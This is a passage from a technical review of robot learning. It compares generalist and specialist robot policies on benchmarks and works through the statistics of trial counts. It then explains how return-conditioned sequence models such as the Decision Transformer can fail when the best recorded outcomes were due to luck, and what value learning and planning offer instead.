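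Researchers could distinguish these cases for Atari by training an Atari-only network and a pooled network at Gato's size, then again at several times that size, with the same number of Atari examples in every run. If the gap disappeared at Gato's size, Gato had been trained on too little Atari data. If it disappeared only in the larger networks, Gato had lacked capacity. A gap that persisted at every size would point to interference. Repeating the pooled runs with an unambiguous label for each game would show whether the network had been confusing its tasks.

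Such a test would take a lot of compute. Gato's training took about four days on 256 of Google's TPU v3 chips. At the original model size, the pooled run would have to last about ten times as long, or roughly six weeks on the same hardware, to train on the 51 games as much as a four-day Atari-only run would. Training the larger networks would take more compute on top of that.

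## Do generalists match specialists in direct comparison?

Published comparisons rarely establish whether a generalist or a specialist does a given job better, because the two usually differ in more than the number of tasks they were trained on.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

A fair comparison between one policy trained on thirty tasks and thirty policies trained on one task each requires both sides to have the same recordings of each test task and the same sensors. A side with more recordings has an advantage unrelated to generality. Similarly, a policy that receives a mug's exact position doesn't have to find the mug in a camera image, so it can score higher without being better at grasping.

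The networks should also be the same size and start from the same pretrained model. Robot models improve quickly, so a generalist built on this year's model may beat specialists built on last year's simply because its pretrained model is newer.

Equal tuning effort is harder to define. If each of the thirty specialists gets a day of tuning, the generalist could reasonably get one day or thirty. A company with a fixed budget would want the totals to match, so the generalist would get thirty days.

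The people who run the trials can change the result too. *RoboChallenge* (Yakefu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes ten real robots that outside developers control over the internet. Three groups of testers ran the same models on two tasks, and the success rates varied considerably. The models' own developers got better results than the other testers because they worked out where the robot tended to succeed and kept placing the objects there, in a way that looked random. Testers who were new to the task got unstable results.

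To prevent this, Yakefu and colleagues use the same photographic overlay as the Toyota researchers. For head-to-head tests, they also propose blind trials in which the tester sets out the objects before a random draw decides which model will run, so that the tester cannot favour one model.

### How many trials it takes

Even a perfectly fair test needs enough trials. The usual approximation for the number of trials per policy is

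$$n \approx \frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true success rates. Setting z_{α/2} to 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist to 5%, and setting z_β to 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one (the test's power). For success rates of 90% and 95%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or about 430 trials per policy. At 200 seconds per trial, comparing two policies on one task would take about 48 hours of robot time.

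Detecting a larger gap takes far fewer trials. About 90 trials per policy are enough to distinguish a 50% success rate from a 70% one. With 25 trials per policy, the true success rates have to be about as far apart as 50% and 85% to be distinguished.

Starting both policies from the same scenes can reduce the number of trials needed to compare them. Only scenes where one policy succeeds and the other fails help show which is better. If the specialist fails in 5% of scenes and the generalist in 10%, including 4% where both fail, about 220 matched pairs are enough to detect the difference.

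Showing that a generalist matches a specialist takes more trials than showing that they differ, because a small test can miss a real difference. If both policies truly succeed 90% of the time, a tester needs about 565 trials of each to show, with the same error limits, that the generalist is no more than five percentage points worse.

### π0.7 and Physical Intelligence's own specialists

The strongest published evidence that a generalist can match specialists comes from π0.7, from April 2026. Ai and colleagues tested it without task-specific fine-tuning against the RL-trained π*0.6 specialists for espresso, box building and two kinds of laundry. They report that it was competitive on every task, with higher throughput on box building and button-up shirts.

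The paper's text gives no trial counts for these comparisons. Ai and colleagues say that success rates on tasks in the training data often exceed 90%, the range where small gaps are hardest to detect. Unless they ran several hundred trials per task, they could have missed a five-point difference in either direction.

They also compared π0.7 with versions of the older π0.6 that they had fine-tuned on demonstrations of single tasks, such as making a peanut butter sandwich, slicing a zucchini and driving through a self-closing door. π0.7 closely matched these specialists on task progress, a measure that gives credit for partly finished tasks. For changing a trash bag, the robot earns three points for each of four stages: getting the bin out, removing the old bag, fitting the new one and putting the bin back. A robot that never fitted the new bag could still earn 9 of the 12 points, so two policies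 with the same progress score may differ considerably in how often they finish the task.

On tasks that need memory, π0.7 did as well as or better than the specialists, which were versions of π0.6 with added memory, some of them fine-tuned for the specific task. These tasks included finding an object in a drawer and putting exactly two scoops of coffee beans into a grinder.

Physical Intelligence built and tested both sides in all these comparisons, and π0.7 had trained on recordings of the π*0.6 specialists practising. π0.7 is also newer than the specialists and had more varied training data. Ai and colleagues did not fine-tune π0.7 for espresso, and a specialist made that way might outperform the generalist. Their results are good evidence that one network can replace the company's previous specialists, but much weaker evidence that specialising no longer helps.

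Ai and colleagues had no specialist to compare with π0.7 at folding shirts on a large industrial robot, so they compared it with people. Ten of their most experienced operators, who had never folded a shirt with that robot, made three attempts each by remote control. The operators and π0.7 both succeeded about 80% of the time. The operators' thirty attempts are compatible with a true success rate from about 61% to 92%, so the two could still differ substantially.

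### Ten specialists with better information

Lee, Heo and Yang (2026), in *UniDex-ViTac*, found that specialists outperformed a generalist. In simulation, they trained ten RL specialists to pick up one object each with a four-fingered robot hand, then trained one generalist to copy 10,000 of the specialists' successful attempts. Success meant lifting the object at least 20 centimetres and holding it for three seconds. In 500 trials per object, the specialists averaged 94.3% and the generalist 68.3%.

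However, the specialists received information that only a simulator can provide, including the object's exact position, speed, mass and friction. They also had a recorded human movement to follow. The generalist had to work from the robot's own joint positions, the points seen by a depth camera, and four touch signals that show only whether each fingertip is in contact with something. Lee and colleagues also tested other combinations of training and inputs:

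| Policy | Main inputs | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Ten specialists, trained by RL | Exact simulator data, human movement | 94.3% |
| One network, trained by RL on all ten objects | Same as the specialists | 56.0% (end of training) |
| One network, copying the specialists | Exact position and identity of the object | 53.4% |
| One network, copying the specialists | Exact position and identity, touch | 58.4% |
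| One network, copying the specialists | Camera points | 55.5% |
| One network, copying the specialists | Camera points, touch | 68.3% |

Adding touch data to the points from the camera raised success by 12.8 points, about half the gap between the generalist and the specialists.

Better information doesn't explain the whole gap, though. The network trained by RL on all ten objects had the same inputs and total amount of practice as the specialists, but it ended training at 56.0%. This is the closest to a like-for-like comparison, and the gap is even larger, at 38 points. Part of this gap may reflect a lack of capacity, since one network of the same size had to learn ten objects. The inputs Lee and colleagues list also leave out the object's shape. A specialist can do without this because it only handles one object, but a shared network may not have enough information to identify the object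 it is about to grasp.

To help find the cause, Lee and colleagues could train ten separate networks, each using the generalist's sensors and copying the recordings for one object. If these networks scored close to 94%, sharing one network would have caused most of the loss. If they scored close to 68%, the likely cause would be weaker sensors and imperfect copying.

The gap also varied by object, from 3.6 points for a bleach bottle to 46.8 for a mug. With 500 trials per object, that variation is too large to be due to chance.

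The specialists can't run on a real robot because they need information from the simulator, so a user can't choose their 94% over the generalist's 68%. The generalist doesn't need that information, and it succeeded in 73 of 110 trials on a real robot, including some with objects it had not trained on.

### Tests by other organisations

Comparisons run by someone other than the model's developer are still uncommon, and few include both generalists and specialists. *RoboArena* (2025) reports more than 600 double-blind comparisons of seven policies on real robots, but all seven are generalists. Its ranking can help a buyer choose among them, but it doesn't show whether a specialist would perform better.

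Yakefu and colleagues tested both specialists and generalists on Table30, their set of 30 tasks. π0.5 succeeded in 42.67% of trials when fine-tuned separately for each task, and in 17.67% when trained on many tasks at once. For the older π0, the figures were 28.33% and 9.00%. These percentages would fit ten trials per task, or 300 per figure, and with that many trials chance is unlikely to explain gaps of 25 and 19 points. But Yakefu and colleagues fine-tuned the specialists themselves, while college volunteers trained the generalists with a different procedure, so some of the gap may come from the difference in experience.

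Generalists have since improved on this benchmark. The *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026), from the developers of the Qwen language models, reports a 45% success rate for their own generalist. That is slightly higher than π0.5 achieved eight months earlier with separate fine-tuning for each task, though newer specialists may also have improved. "Generalist" has a limited meaning here because the rules allow a separate policy for each of the four types of robot, so a developer needs four networks for the 30 tasks instead of 30.

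The scores also depend on developers labelling their entries accurately. Developers run their models on their own computers and send commands to the robots, so Yakefu and colleagues cannot check whether an entry labelled as a generalist is really a collection of individually tuned policies.

*RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest of these evaluations, run in September and October 2026. In one part, testers in homes, offices, food courts and factories made up tasks with whatever objects they had. Two models, whose names the testers didn't know, then attempted each task from the same starting scene. The models had been trained on data from the same type of robot but not fine-tuned for the task. Across 5,699 such comparisons, no model succeeded more than 13% of the time in any of six categories of task. The success rate across all models was 30.7% on tasks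 that people rated 1 to 4 out of 10 for difficulty and 0.4% on those rated 9 or 10.

In the other part, Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned five VLAs separately for each of 20 set tasks and ran 25 trials of each. Every model was given the same 100 demonstrations per task. The best model averaged 82.4% on a low-cost arm called SO-101, 84.0% on a Franka arm and 93.6% on a two-armed robot. On a humanoid, none of the five models completed any task.

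The specialists' 84% and the generalists' 13% are not directly comparable, because the two parts used different tasks and the fine-tuned policies had demonstrations recorded on the same robot in the same place as the test. Even so, 30.7% on the easier improvised tasks is far below 84%, which suggests that much of the current performance of VLAs depends on fine-tuning. The researchers could measure how much by running the untuned models on the 20 set tasks, along with a version trained on each robot's five tasks together.

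Without fine-tuning, MolmoAct2 outperformed the other four VLAs in all six categories of improvised task, but after fine-tuning it did worse than π0.5 on the three robots tested both ways. A company that plans to make specialists therefore can't rely on a ranking of generalists to choose its starting model.

Nguyen and colleagues also had general reasoning models command the robots directly. In 901 comparisons with VLAs, the reasoning model got further in 394, the VLA got further in 265, and the rest were ties. On average, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 12.1 percentage points more of the task than its VLA opponents and GPT-6 Astra completed 11.0 points more, while Grok 4.7 completed 7.5 points less. This supports Apple's finding with AMP1 that a general model can outperform VLAs on unfamiliar tasks, but the advantage here is far smaller. The two studies used different robots, tasks and control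 software, so the results don't show which of these made AMP1's lead so large.

### What an average can hide

In *Jack of All Trades, Master of Some, a Multi-Purpose Transformer Agent*, Gallouédec, Beeching and colleagues (2024) trained an open successor to Gato on games and simulated robots. The model is too old to show what current generalists can do, but they published it with its training data, the expert agents it learned from and a score for each task, so anyone can examine the individual results behind the averages.

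Gallouédec and colleagues' model reached 99.0% of the expert's score in BabyAI, a set of grid-navigation tasks, 84.8% in simulated locomotion and balancing, 65.5% in Meta-World and 14.1% in Atari. These are interquartile means, which leave out the top and bottom quarters of the scores. The ordinary average for BabyAI is 86.2%, and the model scored 2% on one of its 39 tasks. It also scored 1% or less on four of the 50 Meta-World tasks, including basketball. The researchers suspect that its input sometimes didn't show which task to do, since all the Meta-World tasks use the same kinds of observation and action and the model received no prompt.

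In the Atari game Asterix, the model's expert was weak. The model scored 800 points to its expert's 3,700, or 17% of the expert's score after subtracting the score of random play from both. A stronger published agent has scored about 999,000, and the model's score is about 0.06% of that by the same measure.

An average can even favour the less suitable system. In this made-up example, one generalist competes with ten specialists at household tasks:

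| Task | Generalist | Specialist for the task |
|---|---|---|
| Set the table | 98% | 90% |
| Wipe the counter | 97% | 89% |
| Sort the recycling | 96% | 88% |
| Fold towels | 96% | 88% |
| Load the dishwasher | 95% | 87% |
| Put away groceries | 95% | 87% |
| Water the plants | 94% | 86% |
| Sweep the floor | 93% | 86% |
| Make the bed | 92% | 85% |
| Carry a pan of hot oil | 44% | 84% |
| **Average** | **90%** | **87%** |
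| **Lowest** | **44%** | **84%** |

The generalist is better at nine of the ten tasks and has a higher average success rate. If the robot does each task once a day, the generalist fails 1.0 times a day on average and the specialists fail 1.3 times. But on the hot oil task, the generalist fails 0.56 times a day and the specialist 0.16. If a failure with the oil is more than 1.75 times as bad as any other failure, the specialists are the better choice.

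The owner could also use the generalist for nine tasks and the specialist for the pan. This would raise the average to 94% and keep the lowest rate at 84%, but only if the owner had already found the weak task through testing.

Finding a task on which a policy is weak takes more trials than estimating its average success rate. Suppose a policy succeeds 90% of the time on each of ten tasks, and a tester runs ten trials of each. There is about a 52% chance that the policy will succeed seven times or fewer on at least one task, even though its true success rate is the same on all ten. The tester would need to repeat the trials on the lowest-scoring tasks before concluding that the policy is weak on them.

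Specialists' worst results aren't always better than a generalist's. In the UniDex-ViTac tests, the specialists' lowest score was 76% and the generalist's was 48%. But two of the fine-tuned policies that Nguyen and colleagues tested on the Franka arm each failed every trial of one task. LingBot-VLA v2 opened a drawer in all 25 trials but never put a marker in a holder, while MolmoAct2 succeeded with the marker in 88% of trials but never opened the drawer. Both models had 100 demonstrations of each task.

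Success rates also don't show how serious a failure was. On the two-armed robot, testers stopped LingBot-VLA v2's drawer trials after one attempt and NVIDIA GR00T N1.7's microwave trials after nine, because continuing was unsafe. Each model scored 0% on its task, the same score as a policy that never touched anything.

### Delay, hardware and retraining

A success rate doesn't measure how much computing power a policy needs, and it reflects delay only if the test includes moving objects or a tight time limit. In its simplest form, π0.7 takes 38 milliseconds to produce a chunk of actions on an H100, a data-centre graphics card. With memory and generated images of the next subgoal, it takes up to 127 milliseconds. Generating each new set of subgoal images takes another 1.25 seconds on four H100s, though the robot keeps moving in the meantime. The robot carries out 15 or 25 steps of each chunk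 (0.3 to 0.5 seconds of motion on most robots used by π0.7's developer) before switching to a new one.

Replacing the π*0.6 specialists with π0.7 probably changes hardware costs very little, because those specialists are large VLAs too. Hardware costs less for specialists with much smaller networks, such as the peg-inserting policy from the FIERCE work.

The amount of retraining needed depends on what changes. Lee and colleagues trained their ten specialists and collected the recordings in about two days on a single consumer graphics card, or roughly five hours per object. Adding an eleventh object to a set of specialists would take another five hours and leave the other ten policies unchanged. Adding it to the generalist by the same method would also require training that specialist, then retraining the shared network and checking that it could still handle the other ten objects. On a real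 robot, that check would take about ten days if it used 430 trials of 200 seconds for each object.

When a better pretrained model comes out, a company with thirty specialists has to fine-tune thirty times, while a company with one generalist trains once. Both still have to test all thirty tasks. Specialists are cheaper to maintain when the list of tasks changes often, and a generalist is cheaper when the tasks stay the same and the underlying models keep improving.

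## Does asking a sequence model for a good outcome produce one?

Robots and game-playing programs produce far more mediocre recordings than excellent ones. A policy trained to copy all of them will be mediocre too, but keeping only the best leaves little data to learn from. Return conditioning uses all the recordings. The developer labels each recording with its return (the total reward it earned) and trains the policy to predict each action from the history and that return. At deployment, the operator enters a high return, and the policy outputs the actions that went with high returns in the recordings.

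If this works, users can also set the level of performance by changing the return they request. It works in many games and simulations, but it can fail badly when the best recorded results were due to luck.

### The Decision Transformer

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, rewrote each recorded episode as a sequence of desired returns, states and actions:

$$(\hat R_1, s_1, a_1, \hat R_2, s_2, a_2, \ldots, \hat R_T, s_T, a_T), \qquad \hat R_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T} r_k$$

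Here s_t is the state the policy observes at step t, a_t is the action and r_k is the reward at step k. The return-to-go, R̂_t, is the total reward still to come at step t, which a program can add up once the episode has finished. Training is then behaviour cloning conditioned on the return-to-go. In most of the Atari tests, the network read the last 30 steps, with three tokens per step.

At deployment nobody knows the future reward, so the operator supplies a target. Suppose good play in some game earns 90 points, and the operator enters 90. If the network's first action scores 10 points, the software lowers the target to 80 before the next action. Without this subtraction, the target would still be 90 with only a few moves left, a combination that never appears in the recordings.

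Chen and colleagues illustrated the idea with routes through a small network of nodes, where each step subtracts one from the return until the route reaches the goal. They trained the model only on random walks. When they asked for the highest possible return at each node, the model produced the shortest routes.

They also compared the Decision Transformer with conservative Q-learning (CQL), an established method that learns how much reward each action leads to. On nine sets of recordings of simulated walking and hopping, the Decision Transformer averaged 74.7% of an expert's score, CQL 63.9% and plain behaviour cloning 46.4%. Results were more mixed on Atari games, where a professional player's score is set at 100. In Breakout, the Decision Transformer scored 267.5 and CQL 211.1, but the Decision Transformer's three training runs varied widely. In Qbert, it scored 15.4 and CQL 104.2.

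Part of the Decision Transformer's advantage over plain cloning comes from ignoring bad recordings, which a developer could also do by deleting them. Chen and colleagues tested this by cloning only the best tenth of the data. On medium-quality recordings of three simulated bodies, this filtered cloning scored 42.9, 65.9 and 78.8, compared with 42.6, 67.6 and 74.0 for the Decision Transformer. However, finding the best cut-off for the filter requires trials in the environment, which return conditioning avoids.

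*Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that performance follows the requested return up to roughly the best return in the training data, then falls sharply if the operator asks for more. An operator who doesn't know that limit can therefore make the policy perform worse by requesting too high a return.

### Letting the network propose the target

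That limit is different in every game, so a generalist needs a different target for each one. Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, trained one network with 200 million parameters on 41 Atari games, using 4.1 billion steps recorded from game-playing agents at every stage of their training. To avoid choosing targets by hand, they moved the return-to-go after the observation in the sequence and trained the network to predict it.

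The network's prediction, P(R | h), is the distribution of returns that usually followed a history like h. Many of these returns are poor, because many of the recordings came from beginners. The software therefore tilts the distribution towards high returns before drawing a target:

$$P(R \mid h, \text{expert}) \;\propto\; P(R \mid h)\,\exp\!\left(\kappa\,\frac{R - R_{\text{low}}}{R_{\text{high}} - R_{\text{low}}}\right), \qquad \kappa = 10$$

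R_low and R_high are the ends of the return scale, and κ sets the strength of the tilt. With returns rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the factor is e^{10R}. In this example, the network considers the top return unlikely:

| Return | Predicted probability | Factor | Probability after the tilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 1 | 0.03% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 148 | 2% |
| 1 | 10% | 22,026 | 98% |

The tilt still depends on how plausible each return is. If the network gave the top return only a 1 in 10,000 chance and moved the rest of its probability to the middle level, the tilt would raise the top return's chance to about 3.5%. The software draws a new target at every step, and the network predicts an action to match it.

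With this method, the model's interquartile mean score across the 41 games was 126% of the human score, compared with 101% for the recordings it learned from. It beat a behaviour-cloning version in 31 games. Training on all the recordings with return conditioning also worked better than cloning only the best tenth, so the weaker recordings were of some use.

Agents trained on a single game still did better. Lee and colleagues say their model came closer to those agents' performance than the other multi-game methods did, but they trained it only once because of the cost. The recordings came from single-game agents, so this generalist also depended on specialists.

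### Targets that no recording reached

The tilt uses 100 as the top of the scale for every game, although in some games no recorded episode comes near it. Tatematsu and Wachi (2025), in *Target Return Optimizer for Multi-Game Decision Transformer*, found games in which the tilted distribution often produced targets from 60 to 100, although no recorded episode had a return that high.

They replaced the exponential factor with one calculated from each game's recordings. For each level of return, the new factor is the share of episodes at that level that came from the last tenth of an agent's training. They also compared the network's predicted returns over the first 20 steps with the returns in the data, and corrected the prediction when the two disagreed.

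These changes required no retraining. Across 39 games, the average rose from 1.35 to 1.73 times the human score, a gain of 28%. Scores rose by more than 10% in fourteen games and fell by more than 10% in four. In Krull the score rose from 1.0 to 6.3 times the human level, while in Frostbite it fell from 0.50 to 0.19. A badly chosen target can therefore explain much of what looks like a lack of skill. But the model did worse than random play in five games, including Bank Heist and Gravitar, both before and after the change, so a better target does not make up for every weakness in the network.

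### When the best recordings were lucky

Suppose a safe action always pays 5, and a gamble pays 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. The gamble is worth 1 on average. If the recordings contain each action equally often, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a policy asked for 10 will gamble:

$$\pi(\text{gamble} \mid R = 10) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.1}{0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0} = 1$$

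Every recording with a return of 10 contains the gamble, so the policy always gambles and averages 1. Copying all the recordings without a target would average 3. With more data and a larger network, the policy would only reproduce the wrong answer more exactly. The tilt from the Multi-Game Decision Transformer raises the average only to about 1.25. The model predicts returns of 0, 5 and 10 with probabilities of 45%, 50% and 5%, and the tilt raises the probability of 10 to 94%.

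A robot could learn the same mistake from recordings of ordinary chores. Snatching a glass by the rim saves a second or two when the grip holds, so the recordings where this works have the highest returns. Conditioning on a high return selects those recordings and leaves out the ones where the glass broke, which have low returns.

Asking for 5 would solve the first problem, but only because the gamble never pays exactly 5. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) gives an example in which a safe action always pays 1, and one of two gambles sometimes pays 1 too but loses 2.5 on average. A policy asked for 1 takes that gamble a third of the time, so it averages −0.17 instead of the 1 it would get by always choosing the safe action.

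In some cases, no target return produces the best behaviour. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) describes a choice between two actions, each of which gives a reward of 1 or 0. Suppose the good action succeeds 90% of the time, but the recorded agent chose it only 10% of the time. The bad action succeeds 10% of the time, and the agent chose it 90% of the time. Both actions account for equally many successes in the data (0.1 × 0.9 and 0.9 × 0.1), so a policy asked for a reward of 1 picks each half the time and succeeds in 50% of attempts instead of 90%. The only other reward it could be asked for is 0.

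Paster and colleagues point out that standard tests did not reveal this problem because Atari games and simulated walking are nearly deterministic. An action sequence that worked once in such an environment will almost always work again, which is not true of driving or conversation.

### Conditions for a sound request

Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved that a return-conditioned policy comes close to the return requested if three conditions hold. The recordings must include that return from every starting state, with a probability of at least α. The environment must be nearly deterministic, so that an action leads to anything other than its usual result with a probability of at most ε. And the target must fall by exactly the reward received at each step, as it does in the Decision Transformer. With unlimited data, the average shortfall is then at most

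$$\varepsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)H^2$$

for an episode of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1. If one action in a thousand has an unusual result and a tenth of the recordings achieve the target, a policy in a ten-step task falls short by at most 1.2 points out of 10. For a hundred steps the bound is 120 points, more than the maximum return of 100, so it guarantees nothing. This is a worst case, and real policies may do much better. But a robot that sends 50 commands a second for 200 seconds takes 10,000 steps.

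The condition on the recordings is hard to meet even when nothing is random. A return describes a whole episode, so the data must include an episode in which everything went well. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a deterministic task in which the recorded agent rarely earns the next point on the better route. With H steps, the policy needs on the order of 10^{H/2} episodes to learn to prefer that route, which is 100,000 for ten steps and 10 billion for twenty.

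Return conditioning also can't generally combine the good parts of different episodes. Suppose half the recordings show a robot grinding coffee well and then spilling it, and the other half show it grinding badly and then pouring perfectly. No recording has a high total reward, so a model asked for a high total has no example to imitate. The route-finding example avoided this problem because its random walks together included short routes from each point.

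In one of Brandfonbrener and colleagues' simulations, a point has to reach a goal surrounded by a ring that gives a negative reward. The recordings were random walks, and those that reached the goal usually spent longer in the ring than at the goal. The return-conditioned policies didn't learn to achieve a positive return. The policies did well when the reward instead rose gradually towards the goal.

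Paster and colleagues state the condition on luck more generally. A policy can consistently achieve a requested result only if knowing that an episode will end that way doesn't change the prediction of how the environment will respond to each action. The gamble fails this test because knowing that the return will be 10 raises the chance of winning from 10% to 100%.

### Asking for an average

The remedy is to label recordings with an average outcome that luck doesn't affect. In the gambling example, every gamble would be labelled 1, whether it won or lost, and every safe action would be labelled 5. Asking the model for 5 then produces the safe action.

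The difficulty is deciding which recordings to average together. The method by Paster and colleagues, ESPER, trains one network to sort episodes into groups and another to predict what the environment will do next. The sorting network gets a penalty if its groups help the second network predict the next state, so it learns not to group episodes by luck. It gets a reward if the groups help to predict the agent's actions, so that episodes with similar behaviour stay together. The policy then conditions on the average return of a group. The best possible average in each of these tests is 1.0:

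| Task | Conditioning on the return | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four, random element in the opponent's play | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048, a number puzzle | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

Choosing which average to use is harder when there is an opponent, because a high return may only mean that the recorded opponent played badly. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (Tang, Cheng and Kumar, 2025) starts from an earlier method that conditions on the worst an opponent can do but ignores how likely each result is. In its main example, a safe action returns 8. If the opponent plays well, the alternative leads to a position worth 5 with 90% probability and to one worth 15 with 10% probability. The earlier method overrates the alternative because of the rare 15. The paper's method, CART, averages over chance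 first, so it values the alternative at 6 and chooses the safe action.

CART had the best worst-case results in five small invented games. The recordings covered every possible course of play, so the tests show that the principle is correct but not that it works with a real robot's patchy data.

Physical Intelligence's π*0.6 uses a related idea on real robots. It assigns a positive or negative label depending on whether one second of work went better than a value function predicted. In the gambling example, the value function would predict 3, the average of the recordings. The safe action beats this prediction by 2 and a winning gamble beats it by 7, while a losing gamble falls short by 3. If every result above the prediction is labelled positive, ten of every eleven positive labels go to the safe action, and the policy averages about 4.6. But if only the top 5% of results are labelled positive,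 they are all winning gambles, and the policy gambles as it did in the original failure.

### When a model's own action counts as evidence

A sequence model also takes its own past actions as input, and these can mislead it about its task. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call this self-delusion. In the training data, every action came from an expert who knew the task, so the action was evidence about the task. At deployment the model chooses the action itself, perhaps without knowing the task, but still treats it as evidence about the task.

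Imagine a robot in front of a half-laid table, with no indication of whether it should clear the table or finish setting it. The two tasks are equally likely. Experts pick up a plate first 90% of the time when clearing and 10% of the time when setting. The robot's policy happens to pick up a plate, and the model updates its estimate of the task:

$$P(\text{clearing} \mid \text{plate}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1} = 0.9$$

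This would be correct if an expert had picked up the plate. But the robot's choice was a coin toss, so the probability should still be 50%. If the next action is equally typical of clearing, the error compounds. The probability rises to 98.8%, and the robot keeps clearing the table whether or not the owner wanted it cleared.

Ortega and colleagues correct this by removing one factor from Bayes' rule:

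$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

$$P(\theta \mid \mathrm{do}(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

Here θ is the task, a is the action, o is what the model observes afterwards, and do(a) marks an action that the model chose itself. In the second formula, the action doesn't count as evidence about the task, but its result does. Suppose the owner frowns, and a frown is three times as likely if the table needed setting. The correct probability that the task is to clear the table falls from 50% to 25%. For a model that has already moved to 90%, it falls only to 75%, so the model keeps clearing.

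Asking for a high return can involve the same error. Ortega and colleagues note that choosing a goal reveals nothing about the world, but a model that conditions on the goal treats it as evidence, as if the result had already been observed. When an operator asks for a return of 10, the model's calculation assumes that the gamble wins.

### Why a demonstration helps

Self-delusion does little harm when the observations reveal the task. An Atari screen shows which game is running, so the model doesn't need to infer it from its own moves. A demonstration in the prompt, as in Gato, has a similar effect because its actions really come from an expert who knew the task.

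In the table example, three expert actions typical of clearing raise the probability that the task is to clear the table to 99.9%, this time correctly. If the robot's own next action happens to be more typical of setting the table, this false evidence lowers the probability only to 98.8%. Without the demonstration, the same action would have lowered it from 50% to 10%.

A demonstration can't give the model facts that differ between episodes. Ortega and colleagues' main example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog, and an expert who always knows which is which. A model trained on the expert's choices opens a box at random and predicts with certainty that it holds the prize. Showing the model yesterday's successful choice doesn't help if the prize has since moved. A demonstration may also have succeeded by luck, and a recording of a winning gamble looks like expert behaviour.

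To remove the error itself, developers have to change how the model learns. Ortega and colleagues show that supervised training can teach a model to discount its own actions as evidence if the training signal is what an expert would have done in its place.

### Learning values instead

A more direct approach is to learn how good each action is and choose the best. Value-based methods estimate the value of an action, Q(s, a), from the immediate reward and the value of the situation that follows:

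$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r + \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\,\big]$$

Here s is the current state, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. 𝔼 averages over everything that might happen after the action. The gamble therefore gets a value of 1 and the safe action a value of 5, and the operator does not need to know what to ask for.

These methods can also combine episodes. In the coffee example, they estimate the value of having well-ground coffee from the recordings with a perfect pour, provided that the pour works equally well with that coffee. Good grinding then gets a high value even though every recording of it ended in a spill. The data need to include each useful step in some episode, but not necessarily a complete success.

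Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that value-based methods outperformed return conditioning on most of their simulated benchmarks, especially in mazes where the policy had to join parts of different routes. ESPER and CART get their advantage by conditioning on averages, which CART calculates with a form of value learning. Making return conditioning account for luck therefore removes some of the simplicity that made it attractive.

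However, errors in value learning can reinforce each other, because the network's estimates depend on its own estimates for the next state. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that the Decision Transformer beat both value-based methods they tried on a task with only 25 human demonstrations. In Lee and colleagues' Atari experiments, larger Multi-Game Decision Transformers scored higher. Larger CQL models did not, and they did much worse when fine-tuned on new games.

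Those results date from 2022, and value learning has since worked with much larger robot policies. Fine-tuning a policy on its own successes amounts to conditioning on success. Korniak and colleagues found that, in simulated pick-up tasks, this helped π0.5 with unfamiliar objects far less than training a critic did.

### Predicting the consequences and planning

A planner, by contrast, needs a dynamics model, which predicts what will happen after an action, and a measure of how good the result is. Zhu shows that policies and dynamics models are two parts of the same prediction problem:

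$$p(a_t, o_{t+1} \mid h_t) = p(a_t \mid h_t)\; p(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t)$$

One sequence model can learn both factors on the right. The first is a policy, which predicts the action a_t from the history h_t. The second is a dynamics model, which predicts the next observation o_{t+1} given that action.

Schubert, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Generalist Dynamics Model for Control*, used Gato's architecture to compare predicting actions directly with planning. They trained the network to predict observations as well as actions. To plan, the software generates many random action sequences, and the network predicts the result of each. The robot carries out the first action of the best sequence, then the software plans again.

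The network was trained on recordings of up to 10,000 simulated creatures with different limbs and joints, then tested on ten new ones. With planning, the larger of two models reached about half the maximum return. The same weights did not generalise significantly when used as a policy, even though the policy was prompted with optimal behaviour and the planner had no prompt. A policy trained on a single creature reached about 80% of the maximum return on that creature, so neither the recordings nor the type of network explains the poor result.

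Schubert and colleagues suggest that knowledge of physics transfers between creatures more easily than knowledge of how to move well. One creature moves best by walking like a centipede and another by rolling, but both obey the same laws of motion. Planning with random actions may also keep the network from repeating the same mistake.

Training on other bodies also reduced the data needed for a new task. After training on 80 other simulated environments, the network needed 100 to 1,000 times less data to learn to predict the motion of a pole balanced on a cart than the same network trained from scratch. But an ordinary RL method with no dynamics model reached expert performance on this task after about 200 episodes, sooner than the fine-tuned model did.

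Planning is also slow. A model with 77 million parameters predicted about 500 tokens a second on one processor core. For a simulated humanoid with 67 sensor values, predicting 20 steps ahead takes 1,340 tokens, or about 2.7 seconds per candidate plan. A policy can suggest good plans so that fewer need to be tested. When Schubert and colleagues used the same network both to suggest actions and to predict their results, the humanoid stayed standing better than when they used it for only one of these.

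A planner that simulates each plan only once can still choose one that succeeded by luck. Suppose it considers 64 risky plans and 64 safe ones. There is a 99.9% chance that at least one risky plan succeeds in simulation, and that plan will look best. Averaging many simulations of each plan solves this but multiplies the delay.

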